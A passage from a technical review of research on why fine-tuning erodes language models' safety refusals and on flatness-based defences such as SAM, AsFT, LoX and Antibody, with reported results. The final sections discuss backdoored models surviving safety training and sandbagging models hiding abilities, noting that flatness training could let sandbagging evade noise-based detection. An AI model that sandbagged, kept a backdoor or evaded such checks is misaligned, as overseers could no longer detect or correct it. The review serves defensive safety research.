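Springer and colleagues' theory also favours gentle training, despite its language about inevitability. It predicts that damage to safety grows with the fourth power of training time, which is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If the theory is right, halving the learning rate would cut this damage by a factor of 16, but early progress on the new task by only a factor of two. Even if the gradient pointed partly towards unsafe weights from the start, the damage would fall by a factor of four.

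Not every setting has such a simple effect. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 0.00005. But harmfulness was highest with about 50 to 100 of the selected examples and declined as the dataset grew, perhaps because the larger sets contained more examples with no bearing on safety. It also peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) finds wide variation between models, training settings, datasets and methods of measuring safety. It notes that people normally choose LoRA settings for performance on the new task, so that choice does not favour settings that preserve refusals.

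Good settings can't fully explain how much safety a model keeps, because Cao and colleagues' copies of Llama-3.1-8B were fine-tuned for the same number of steps on the same number of examples but lost very different amounts of safety. Kwak and colleagues also propose keeping a moving average of the weights during training. Each update mixes a little of the newest weights into the average, so the average changes more smoothly than the weights themselves and stays closer to the original model. They report that this works better than existing methods that need extra safety data.

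### A basin that is wide in one direction

Another way to limit the damage is to control the direction of fine-tuning as well as its length. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and call the difference the alignment direction. They then compare how far a model's weights can move along this direction, and along one obtained by training on harmful data, before safety fails.

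| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The distances are relative to the scale used for each model, so only the ratios are easy to compare. They confirm that one model can tolerate large changes in some directions and only small ones in others. Yang and colleagues call this a narrow safety basin, and their method, AsFT, tries to keep fine-tuning inside it. It adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

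task loss + *λ* · (length of the movement perpendicular to the alignment direction)²

Here *λ* is the strength of the penalty, not a curvature. The penalty in effect adds a safety term to an objective that had none.

In their main test, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to classify news articles, with harmful examples making up between 0% and 20% of the data. Averaged over these mixtures, the model gave unsafe replies 21.5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.1% of the time after AsFT. Accuracy on the news task was about the same, at 83.3% and 83.8%. When the data contained no harmful examples, the unsafe reply rates were 2.4% and 1.6%, so there was little damage to prevent. The results are therefore stronger evidence that AsFT helps when the data is contaminated than when it is clean. AsFT worked well with penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10, and it kept harm low over a wider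 range of learning rates than two methods that rely on safety data.

It's less clear that AsFT works for the reason Yang and colleagues give, which is that movement perpendicular to the alignment direction is the main source of harm. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given line. That includes the random directions that Peng and colleagues found to be safe over a considerable distance. If the alignment direction is a single line, the penalty applies to nearly all movement, so it may protect safety largely by keeping the weights close to where they started.

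Yang and colleagues also tried penalising movement along the alignment direction instead, but harmful replies remained common. Both explanations predict this result, because very little of a typical update lies along that direction. Lisa, which limits how far training drifts, is a better comparison. Its best version averaged 14.5% unsafe replies in the main test, compared with 4.1% for AsFT. This suggests that AsFT does more than restrict distance, although the two methods differ in other ways.

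### What fine-tuning leaves intact

A model that has stopped refusing after fine-tuning may retain much of what it needs to refuse. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the loss landscapes of Llama-3-8B before and after fine-tuning. They moved the weights along two directions, measured the loss on 32 examples at each point of a 20-by-20 grid, and correlated the curvature patterns of the two models. By this measure, the landscape changed by only 1.46% for harmful content, compared with 20.37% for general instructions.

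Bach and colleagues also compared each example's loss before and after fine-tuning. Across six models, the correlation between the two was 0.77 to 0.995 for harmful content and at most 0.51 for general instructions. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the safety mechanisms largely intact but shifts them to less influential regions of weight space.

These measures describe shape, however, and refusals can disappear while the shape stays the same. If fine-tuning reduced the losses on three harmful answers from 8, 9 and 10 to 4, 5 and 6, the losses before and after would correlate perfectly, even though all three answers had become much more likely. Lowering a whole loss landscape by the same amount doesn't change its curvature either. Behaviour depends on whether compliance has become more likely than refusal, which neither measure tracks.

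The models became less safe even though the shape was preserved. After LoRA training on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of harmful replies rose from 1.4% to 25.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from zero to 24.7% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Guo and colleagues offer a compatible explanation of what survives. They translated each layer's activity into the words it made likely at the start of a reply. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal still grew stronger through the later layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and finished higher. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals, and starting the reply with a fixed refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without changing any weights. By contrast, the loss of a long gene in Tannenbaum and Shakhnovich's model makes repair practically impossible.

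Bach and colleagues use curvature to make such repairs without undoing what the model learned in fine-tuning. Their method raises the loss on harmful examples while trying to protect the loss on useful ones. The direction of the change is

*H*⁻¹*g*

where *g* is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and *H* is the Hessian of the loss on useful ones. Multiplying by the inverse of *H* makes the step small in directions where useful behaviour is sensitive and larger where it isn't.

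Suppose the loss on useful examples has curvatures of 100 and 1 along two weights, and the loss on harmful examples rises equally fast along both. An ordinary gradient step that raises the harmful loss by 0.1 moves each weight by 0.05 and raises the useful loss by about 0.126. The curvature-aware step that raises the harmful loss by the same amount moves the first weight by about 0.001 and the second by 0.099, and raises the useful loss by only about 0.005. For a real model, Bach and colleagues approximate the inverse Hessian and adjust only the LoRA weights, because the full calculation would be far too large.

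The repair reduced harmful replies from 25.5% to 3.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's score on school mathematics rose from 72.4% to 76.5%, above the original model's 75.2%, so the method restored safety without damaging general ability. The loss on the fine-tuning task rose slightly, from 1.2 to 1.3.

When Bach and colleagues forced Llama-3.1-8B to begin its replies with words that weren't a refusal, the repaired model gave harmful answers to 63.0% of requests. This was less than the fine-tuned model's 78.4% before the repair, but more than the original model's 47.4%.

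## Experiments that make minima flatter on purpose

Flat and sharp models usually also differ in size, training data and confidence, so comparing them can't show that flatness itself protects a model. A more direct test is to take two copies of the same model, train one with a method that should make it flatter, and then disturb both. The cleanest experiments of this kind measured only general ability, and those that measured safety often changed something besides flatness.

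### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The best-known method is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), from Foret and colleagues. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights, whereas SAM lowers the highest loss within a small distance *ρ* of them. Finding that worst point exactly would take too long, so each training step approximates it:

1. Calculate the gradient and move the weights a distance *ρ* uphill.
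2. Calculate the gradient again at this higher point, go back to the original weights, and use the second gradient to take an ordinary step downhill.

Each step needs two gradient calculations, so SAM roughly doubles the cost of training.

The two-weight model from the rescaling example shows why this leads to flatter minima. Its output is *ab* and its target is 1, so it has a sharp minimum at *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1 and a flat one at *a* = *b* = 1. Suppose training has almost settled at the sharp minimum, with *b* still alternating between 0.11 and 0.09. The slope of the loss along *a* is 0.011 at the first value and −0.009 at the second, so the average is only 0.001. If *ρ* is 0.05, SAM measures the slopes at about *b* = 0.16 and *b* = 0.04, where they are 0.096 and −0.024. These average 0.036, so SAM moves *a* towards the flatter setting 36 times as fast as ordinary training does.

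Although SAM looks for the worst nearby point, it doesn't necessarily produce worst-case flatness. Watts and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that SAM reduces the Hessian's trace when each step uses a single example, and its largest eigenvalue when each step uses all the data. They trained with small batches, so they expected SAM to reduce mainly the trace, which measures average-case flatness.

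### What SAM preserves

Watts and colleagues pretrained small language models of 20 to 150 million weights, some with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and some with SAM, to flatten the general loss on web text. They then fine-tuned the models on computer code, mathematics, instructions or writing about music, and measured how much the loss on web text rose. They compared models that had reached the same loss on the new data, so that no model would look robust just because it had learned less.

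SAM helped most when models were fine-tuned on code or music. Fine-tuning a 60-million-weight model on StarCoder, a collection of computer code, raised its web-text loss by 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. Pretraining used 192 billion tokens in both cases. SAM helped least when models were fine-tuned on instructions, probably because these most resemble the pretraining text. It still outperformed AdamW when fine-tuning also penalized changes to important weights.

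The SAM models also withstood Gaussian noise and rounding better than the AdamW models. After 24 billion tokens, 4-bit rounding raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM. After longer pretraining, which makes models more sensitive, the increase was two to three times as large with AdamW as with SAM.

Ordinary training settings can have a similar effect. Models forgot less when they were trained with a higher peak learning rate or a shorter final phase of learning rate decay. This fits the stability limit of 2/*η*. Some of these settings made the undisturbed model worse, so a developer who only minimized pretraining loss would miss the benefit.

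To test the method on a larger model, Watts and colleagues used OLMo-2-1B, which has about a billion weights and had already been trained on four trillion tokens. They trained two copies for another 50 billion tokens each, one with SAM and the other with AdamW. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics questions, the SAM copy had lost 31% less of its general ability than the AdamW copy. It lost 22% less after fine-tuning on a second mathematics dataset and 35% less after fine-tuning on a dataset of instructions. The paper's results section reports gains on all four datasets, including music, but its conclusion reports no gain on music.

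The SAM copy also lost 40% less general ability when its weights were stored in four bits, but most of that advantage came from one test.

| | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests, AdamW | 43.2 | 38.9 |
| Average of ten tests, SAM | 42.9 | 40.6 |
| School mathematics alone, AdamW | 44.0 | 21.6 |
| School mathematics alone, SAM | 42.5 | 35.2 |

School mathematics accounts for about four-fifths of the difference between the two 4-bit averages. Measured from the same starting point, the SAM copy lost only about 17% less on the other nine tests. Flatter training therefore seems to have protected mathematics, a fragile skill, very well and the other skills only slightly.

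On average, the SAM copy starts 0.3 points behind and finishes 1.7 points ahead, as the theory predicts for a genotype on the broad plateau once mutation is frequent enough. The experiment can't show whether refusals would behave like the fragile skill or like the others, because a model at this stage has had no safety training.

### Does lower curvature explain the gain?

Watts and colleagues found that SAM models forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss. This comparison tested whether SAM models forget less only because SAM learns more slowly, in which case a SAM model might resemble an AdamW model that had stopped training early, before it became sensitive. On three of the five datasets, AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss had fallen to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving.

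Another possible explanation for the gain is that fine-tuning moves a SAM model's weights less far. To test this, Watts and colleagues measured the curvature along the direction in which each fine-tuning run moved the weights, which doesn't depend on the distance moved. This curvature was lower in SAM models at every amount of pretraining, and it also fell steadily as the peak learning rate rose. They conclude that the gain came from lower curvature, not from smaller changes to the weights.

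This is good evidence that flatness contributed, but shorter steps may also have helped. Curvature also doesn't precisely explain the size of the gain. The second-order formula overestimates forgetting by more for AdamW than for SAM, so it exaggerates the difference between them.

The result does support the fourth link in the prediction, at least for ordinary data. SAM had no information about the later task, but it still reduced curvature in the directions that fine-tuning took. Those directions are far from random, so flatness can protect against more than random changes to the weights.

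### Gaussian noise at every step

Chen and colleagues flattened the general loss in random directions instead of the steepest one. For each example in a batch, their optimiser adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights and computes the gradient at the noisy weights. It then applies the average gradient to the original weights. In expectation, this minimises the loss plus the noise penalty, (*s*²/2) · Tr(*H*). Like mutation, the noise returns at every step, but there is only one model, so there is no competition.

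They used this optimiser, with a noise scale of 0.01, to pretrain a 127-million-weight model on web text for 300,000 steps. They trained a second model with AdamW, then fine-tuned both on Alpaca's instructions without adding noise.

| Loss on web text | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.94 | 3.49 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.97 | 3.37 | 0.40 |

Again, the flatter model started slightly worse and ended up better. It learned the new instructions at nearly the same rate as the other model, so slow learning can't explain why it forgot less. Chen and colleagues' optimiser also preserved more than SAM did in the same experiment.

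Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's tolerance of Gaussian noise predicts how well it withstands ordinary fine-tuning. Their optimisers ranked consistently on both measures across several fine-tuning datasets, but they tested only one small model, which had no refusals to measure. In a large model, tolerance of random noise guarantees almost nothing about any particular direction, so the benefit must arise because the loss also happens to become flatter in the directions that ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights.

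Learning new data at normal speed is good for usefulness but less reassuring for safety. A model that keeps its old knowledge while learning new tasks at this speed may learn to comply with harmful requests just as quickly.

### Refining refusals with random perturbations

Liu and colleagues applied a similar idea directly to the safety loss. They first gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary gradient-based safety training. Then they disturbed one layer at a time, with noise and with rounding, to find the layers where this raised the safety loss most. They refined those layers with a zeroth-order method, which on average lowers the safety loss under random noise.

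These are the shares of replies that Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe at each stage:

| Change to the model | Original model | After safety training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 18.3% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 37.0% | 25.0% | 17.7% |
| Weight noise, scale 2 | 22.3% | 10.7% | 9.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. Refinement made a clear difference only when both weights and activations were quantized to four bits, where it accounted for 7 of the 19 points of improvement. Under the strongest weight noise, it lowered two of the three safety measures and raised the third, each by about a point.

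Liu and colleagues also tried refinement without selecting particular layers. All three measures under the strongest weight noise stayed exactly the same, which is surprising because the method is meant to smooth out random weight noise. This version reduced the HarmBench rate for 4-bit weights from 9.0% to 6.7%, while the version with selected layers left it at 9.0%. These results are hard to explain if the benefit comes from a loss that is flatter in random directions.

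The extra training steps alone do not explain why refinement helps. A model with 100 ordinary steps and 10 zeroth-order steps had a lower average attack success rate under every disturbance than a model with 110 ordinary steps. The comparison did not measure curvature, however, so the zeroth-order steps could have helped in some way other than flattening the loss.

Liu and colleagues also prove that one refinement step improves robustness if ordinary training has fully converged. They define robustness as the gap between the average loss under noise and the loss without noise. That gap can shrink because the model gets worse without noise, though the unchanged 5.7% suggests this wasn't a serious problem here. Refinement took 152 seconds, after 1,147 seconds of ordinary training, and used about a third of the memory.

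### Flattening a small group of neurons

Yang and colleagues traced most of the worst-case rise in safety loss to a few neurons and designed a method called ShaPO to target them. ShaPO applies SAM's two steps to the safety loss, but the uphill step changes only the 1% of neurons most closely related to safety.

The researchers tested the result on unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, and with up to 40% of the human preferences in the training data reversed. Neither test changes the finished model's weights, so the experiments examine whether flatter safety training generalises better, not whether it survives noise, rounding or fine-tuning.

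The most useful comparison varies only which neurons the uphill step disturbs. All versions start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of replies.

| Neurons disturbed in Llama-3-8B | Unsafe replies, familiar requests | Unsafe replies, unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 26.6% | 28.8% |
| Random selection | 26.9% | 28.6% |
| All | 25.6% | 26.8% |
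| Safety-related selection | 27.3% | 26.3% |

Flattening the selected neurons lowered the rate on unfamiliar requests by 2.5 points, only half a point more than flattening everything did. Dr.DPO, a variant of the training objective that allows for unreliable preferences, lowered the rate to 3.7% without deliberate flattening. ShaPO's best results are far better than ordinary DPO's, but flatness can't explain most of the difference.

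Yang and colleagues also measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which was 15.0 after DPO, 9.5 after Dr.DPO and 6.2 after ShaPO. The ShaPO model was both the flattest and the safest. By their formula for how far weights can safely move, the drop from 9.5 to 6.2 would allow about 23% more movement if nothing else changed. But Dr.DPO also reduced the eigenvalue, although it isn't designed to, so flatness may partly be a by-product of training that makes a model more confident in safe replies.

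ShaPO also did well with reversed preference labels. But the version that did best used guidance from a separate reward model trained without the reversed labels, so its success in that test is weak evidence that flatness helped.

### Moving further into the safe region

The strongest results against later fine-tuning come from *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a method that needs no training. It takes the change that safety training made to a model's weights and finds the main patterns in that change using singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into simple patterns ordered by size. It then adds those patterns to the model again at 1.25 times their original strength. The main experiment used only the six largest patterns in each table of weights.

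They did this to a version of Llama-2-7B that they had safety-trained on 65,600 pairs of replies. They then fine-tuned the model with and without the extra change and measured its attack success rate in each case.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca instructions | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly instructions | 52% | 7% |
| Examples that alter the model's identity | 84.3% | 42.3% |
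| Openly harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

The model protected with LoX still learned the new tasks. Its accuracy in mathematics was 36.5%, compared with 37.1% without LoX, and after training on Dolly it was slightly more helpful than the unprotected model. When Perin and colleagues trained longer on Dolly and chose the most helpful version of each model, the rates were 33% with LoX and 60% without it. Slower learning therefore doesn't explain the protection, though longer training weakens it.

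LoX also failed in some settings. With a high learning rate on the mathematics data, it did no better than the unprotected model, and after two passes through the data it did worse. In Mistral-7B, it reduced the rate after training on Alpaca by only three points. In a Llama model whose safety training used only 22,500 pairs, it raised the rate after training on the identity examples from 69.3% to 81.3%. Adding too much of the safety change also makes the model produce meaningless output, which limits how much can be added.

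Perin and colleagues attribute LoX's protection to flatness. They plotted attack success rates around the model, with the direction of the LoX change on one axis and the direction of fine-tuning on the other. The original model sits in a narrow safe region, and fine-tuning moves it out of that region. LoX moves the model into a wide safe region, where it stays safe after the same fine-tuning.

But a plot of pass/fail results can look flat without the underlying loss being flatter. In the earlier example, where the refusal margin was 5 in log-odds, a typical shift of 3 flipped about 5% of refusals. With a margin of 10, the same shift would flip only about 0.04%. The model with the larger margin would look much flatter, even though changing the weights shifts its log-odds just as much.

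Strengthening the main patterns from safety training could easily increase the margin in this way. All the models had an attack success rate of zero before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from that rate which preferred refusal more strongly. LoX may therefore be closer to extra safety training than to flattening.

More safety training sometimes helps by itself. For Llama, increasing the number of pairs from 22,500 to 65,600 cut the rate after fine-tuning on mathematics from 47% to 11%. Adding LoX to the model trained on fewer pairs cut it to 13%. But the additional pairs made Llama more vulnerable to the identity examples and Mistral more vulnerable after mathematics, so more safety training isn't a complete explanation either. Measuring the log-odds of refusal before and after fine-tuning would show how much of the protection comes from a larger margin and how much from lower sensitivity.

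### Making harmful data less effective

For a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, the main danger is that some of the data contains harmful answers. Fine-tuning on these lowers the loss on harmful answers. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, therefore flatten that loss during safety training. They define its sharpness as the largest drop that any step within a fixed distance can produce:

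*L*(current weights) − lowest *L* within distance *ρ*

Here *L* is the loss on harmful answers. A safe model isn't at a minimum of this loss, so flattening the loss mainly means reducing its slope. The aim is to keep harmful answers unlikely even after small changes to the model.

Antibody has two other parts. During fine-tuning, it gives less weight to examples where the model is much more likely to refuse than to give the answer in the data. During safety training, it also moves the weights a short distance towards harmful behaviour and trains the model to refuse from that point. Nguyen and colleagues added the parts one at a time to Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful.

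| Defence | Harmful replies | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Flatter loss on harmful answers | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Plus reduced weight for suspicious examples | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Plus refusal training from disturbed weights | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Flattening alone produced about half of the total reduction, and accuracy on the new task rose. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that flattening a safety-related loss can protect refusals against fine-tuning. But the flattening also required training with harmful examples that the control model hadn't seen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flatness.

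The result also depends on flattening the right loss in the right direction. Flattening the general loss might not reduce the slope towards harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues targeted the direction that harmful fine-tuning takes, which developers can estimate in advance from examples of harmful answers. Developers would find it harder to predict how fine-tuning on an unrelated task might weaken refusals, especially if the task's gradient turns towards the sensitive directions only later, as Springer and colleagues propose.

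Harmless fine-tuning was a weak test of this. When the mathematics data contained no harmful examples, only 2.1% of replies were harmful after ordinary safety training, compared with 1.0% for Antibody. In another test, which mixed 20% harmful examples into data from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, 24.2% of replies were still harmful with the full method, down from 39.5%. The method had also begun to weaken by the time the fine-tuning learning rate reached ten times its usual value.

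A small slope may offer less protection when all the data is harmful. AdamW, which Nguyen and colleagues used for fine-tuning, divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients. In a mixed dataset, the gradients from harmful examples stay small compared with those from ordinary ones. If every gradient were small, AdamW would enlarge the steps and could undo much of the protection. The published tests used datasets with no more than 25% harmful examples. Someone who downloads a model can use any mixture and also leave out the part of Antibody that reduces the weight of suspicious examples.

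Developers face a similar problem with unlearning, which is training that removes particular knowledge from a model. Further training can bring the knowledge back, so Fan and colleagues (2025) applied SAM to try to make the removal last. Lang and colleagues (2026) report in *Downgrade to Upgrade* that simpler optimisers make unlearning more robust. Here flatness would keep the removed knowledge from returning, much as Antibody tries to use it to keep a model refusing harmful requests.

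### Flatness can preserve unwanted behaviour

All of these methods depend on the developer's choice of loss to separate good behaviour from bad. SAM applied to the general loss should preserve whatever helps a model predict text, including dangerous knowledge. A model that always complied with harmful requests could also have a flat loss on harmful answers, and Antibody avoids this outcome only by also training the model to refuse. Perin and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of the LoX change could weaken safety.

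There is evidence that unwanted behaviour can persist, though it doesn't show that flatness is responsible. Liu and colleagues cite work in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models with hidden backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, and found that the backdoors survived safety training. Turner, Soligo and colleagues' finding that broad misalignment is more stable than narrow misalignment is further evidence of such persistence.

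Another unwanted behaviour, sandbagging, appears to be fragile. A sandbagging model deliberately performs worse than it can. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues also cite, adding noise to the weights of such models revealed their hidden abilities. Sandbagging was therefore less robust to noise than the abilities it concealed, so adding noise can help detect it. If training for flatness also made sandbagging robust to noise, this test could stop working.

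A direct experiment would train the same backdoor into a flat model and a sharp one, equally strong at the start, and measure how much safety training is needed to remove the backdoor from each. If the flat model needed more, developers would have a reason to look for unwanted behaviour before flattening a model, because the behaviour would be harder to remove afterwards.
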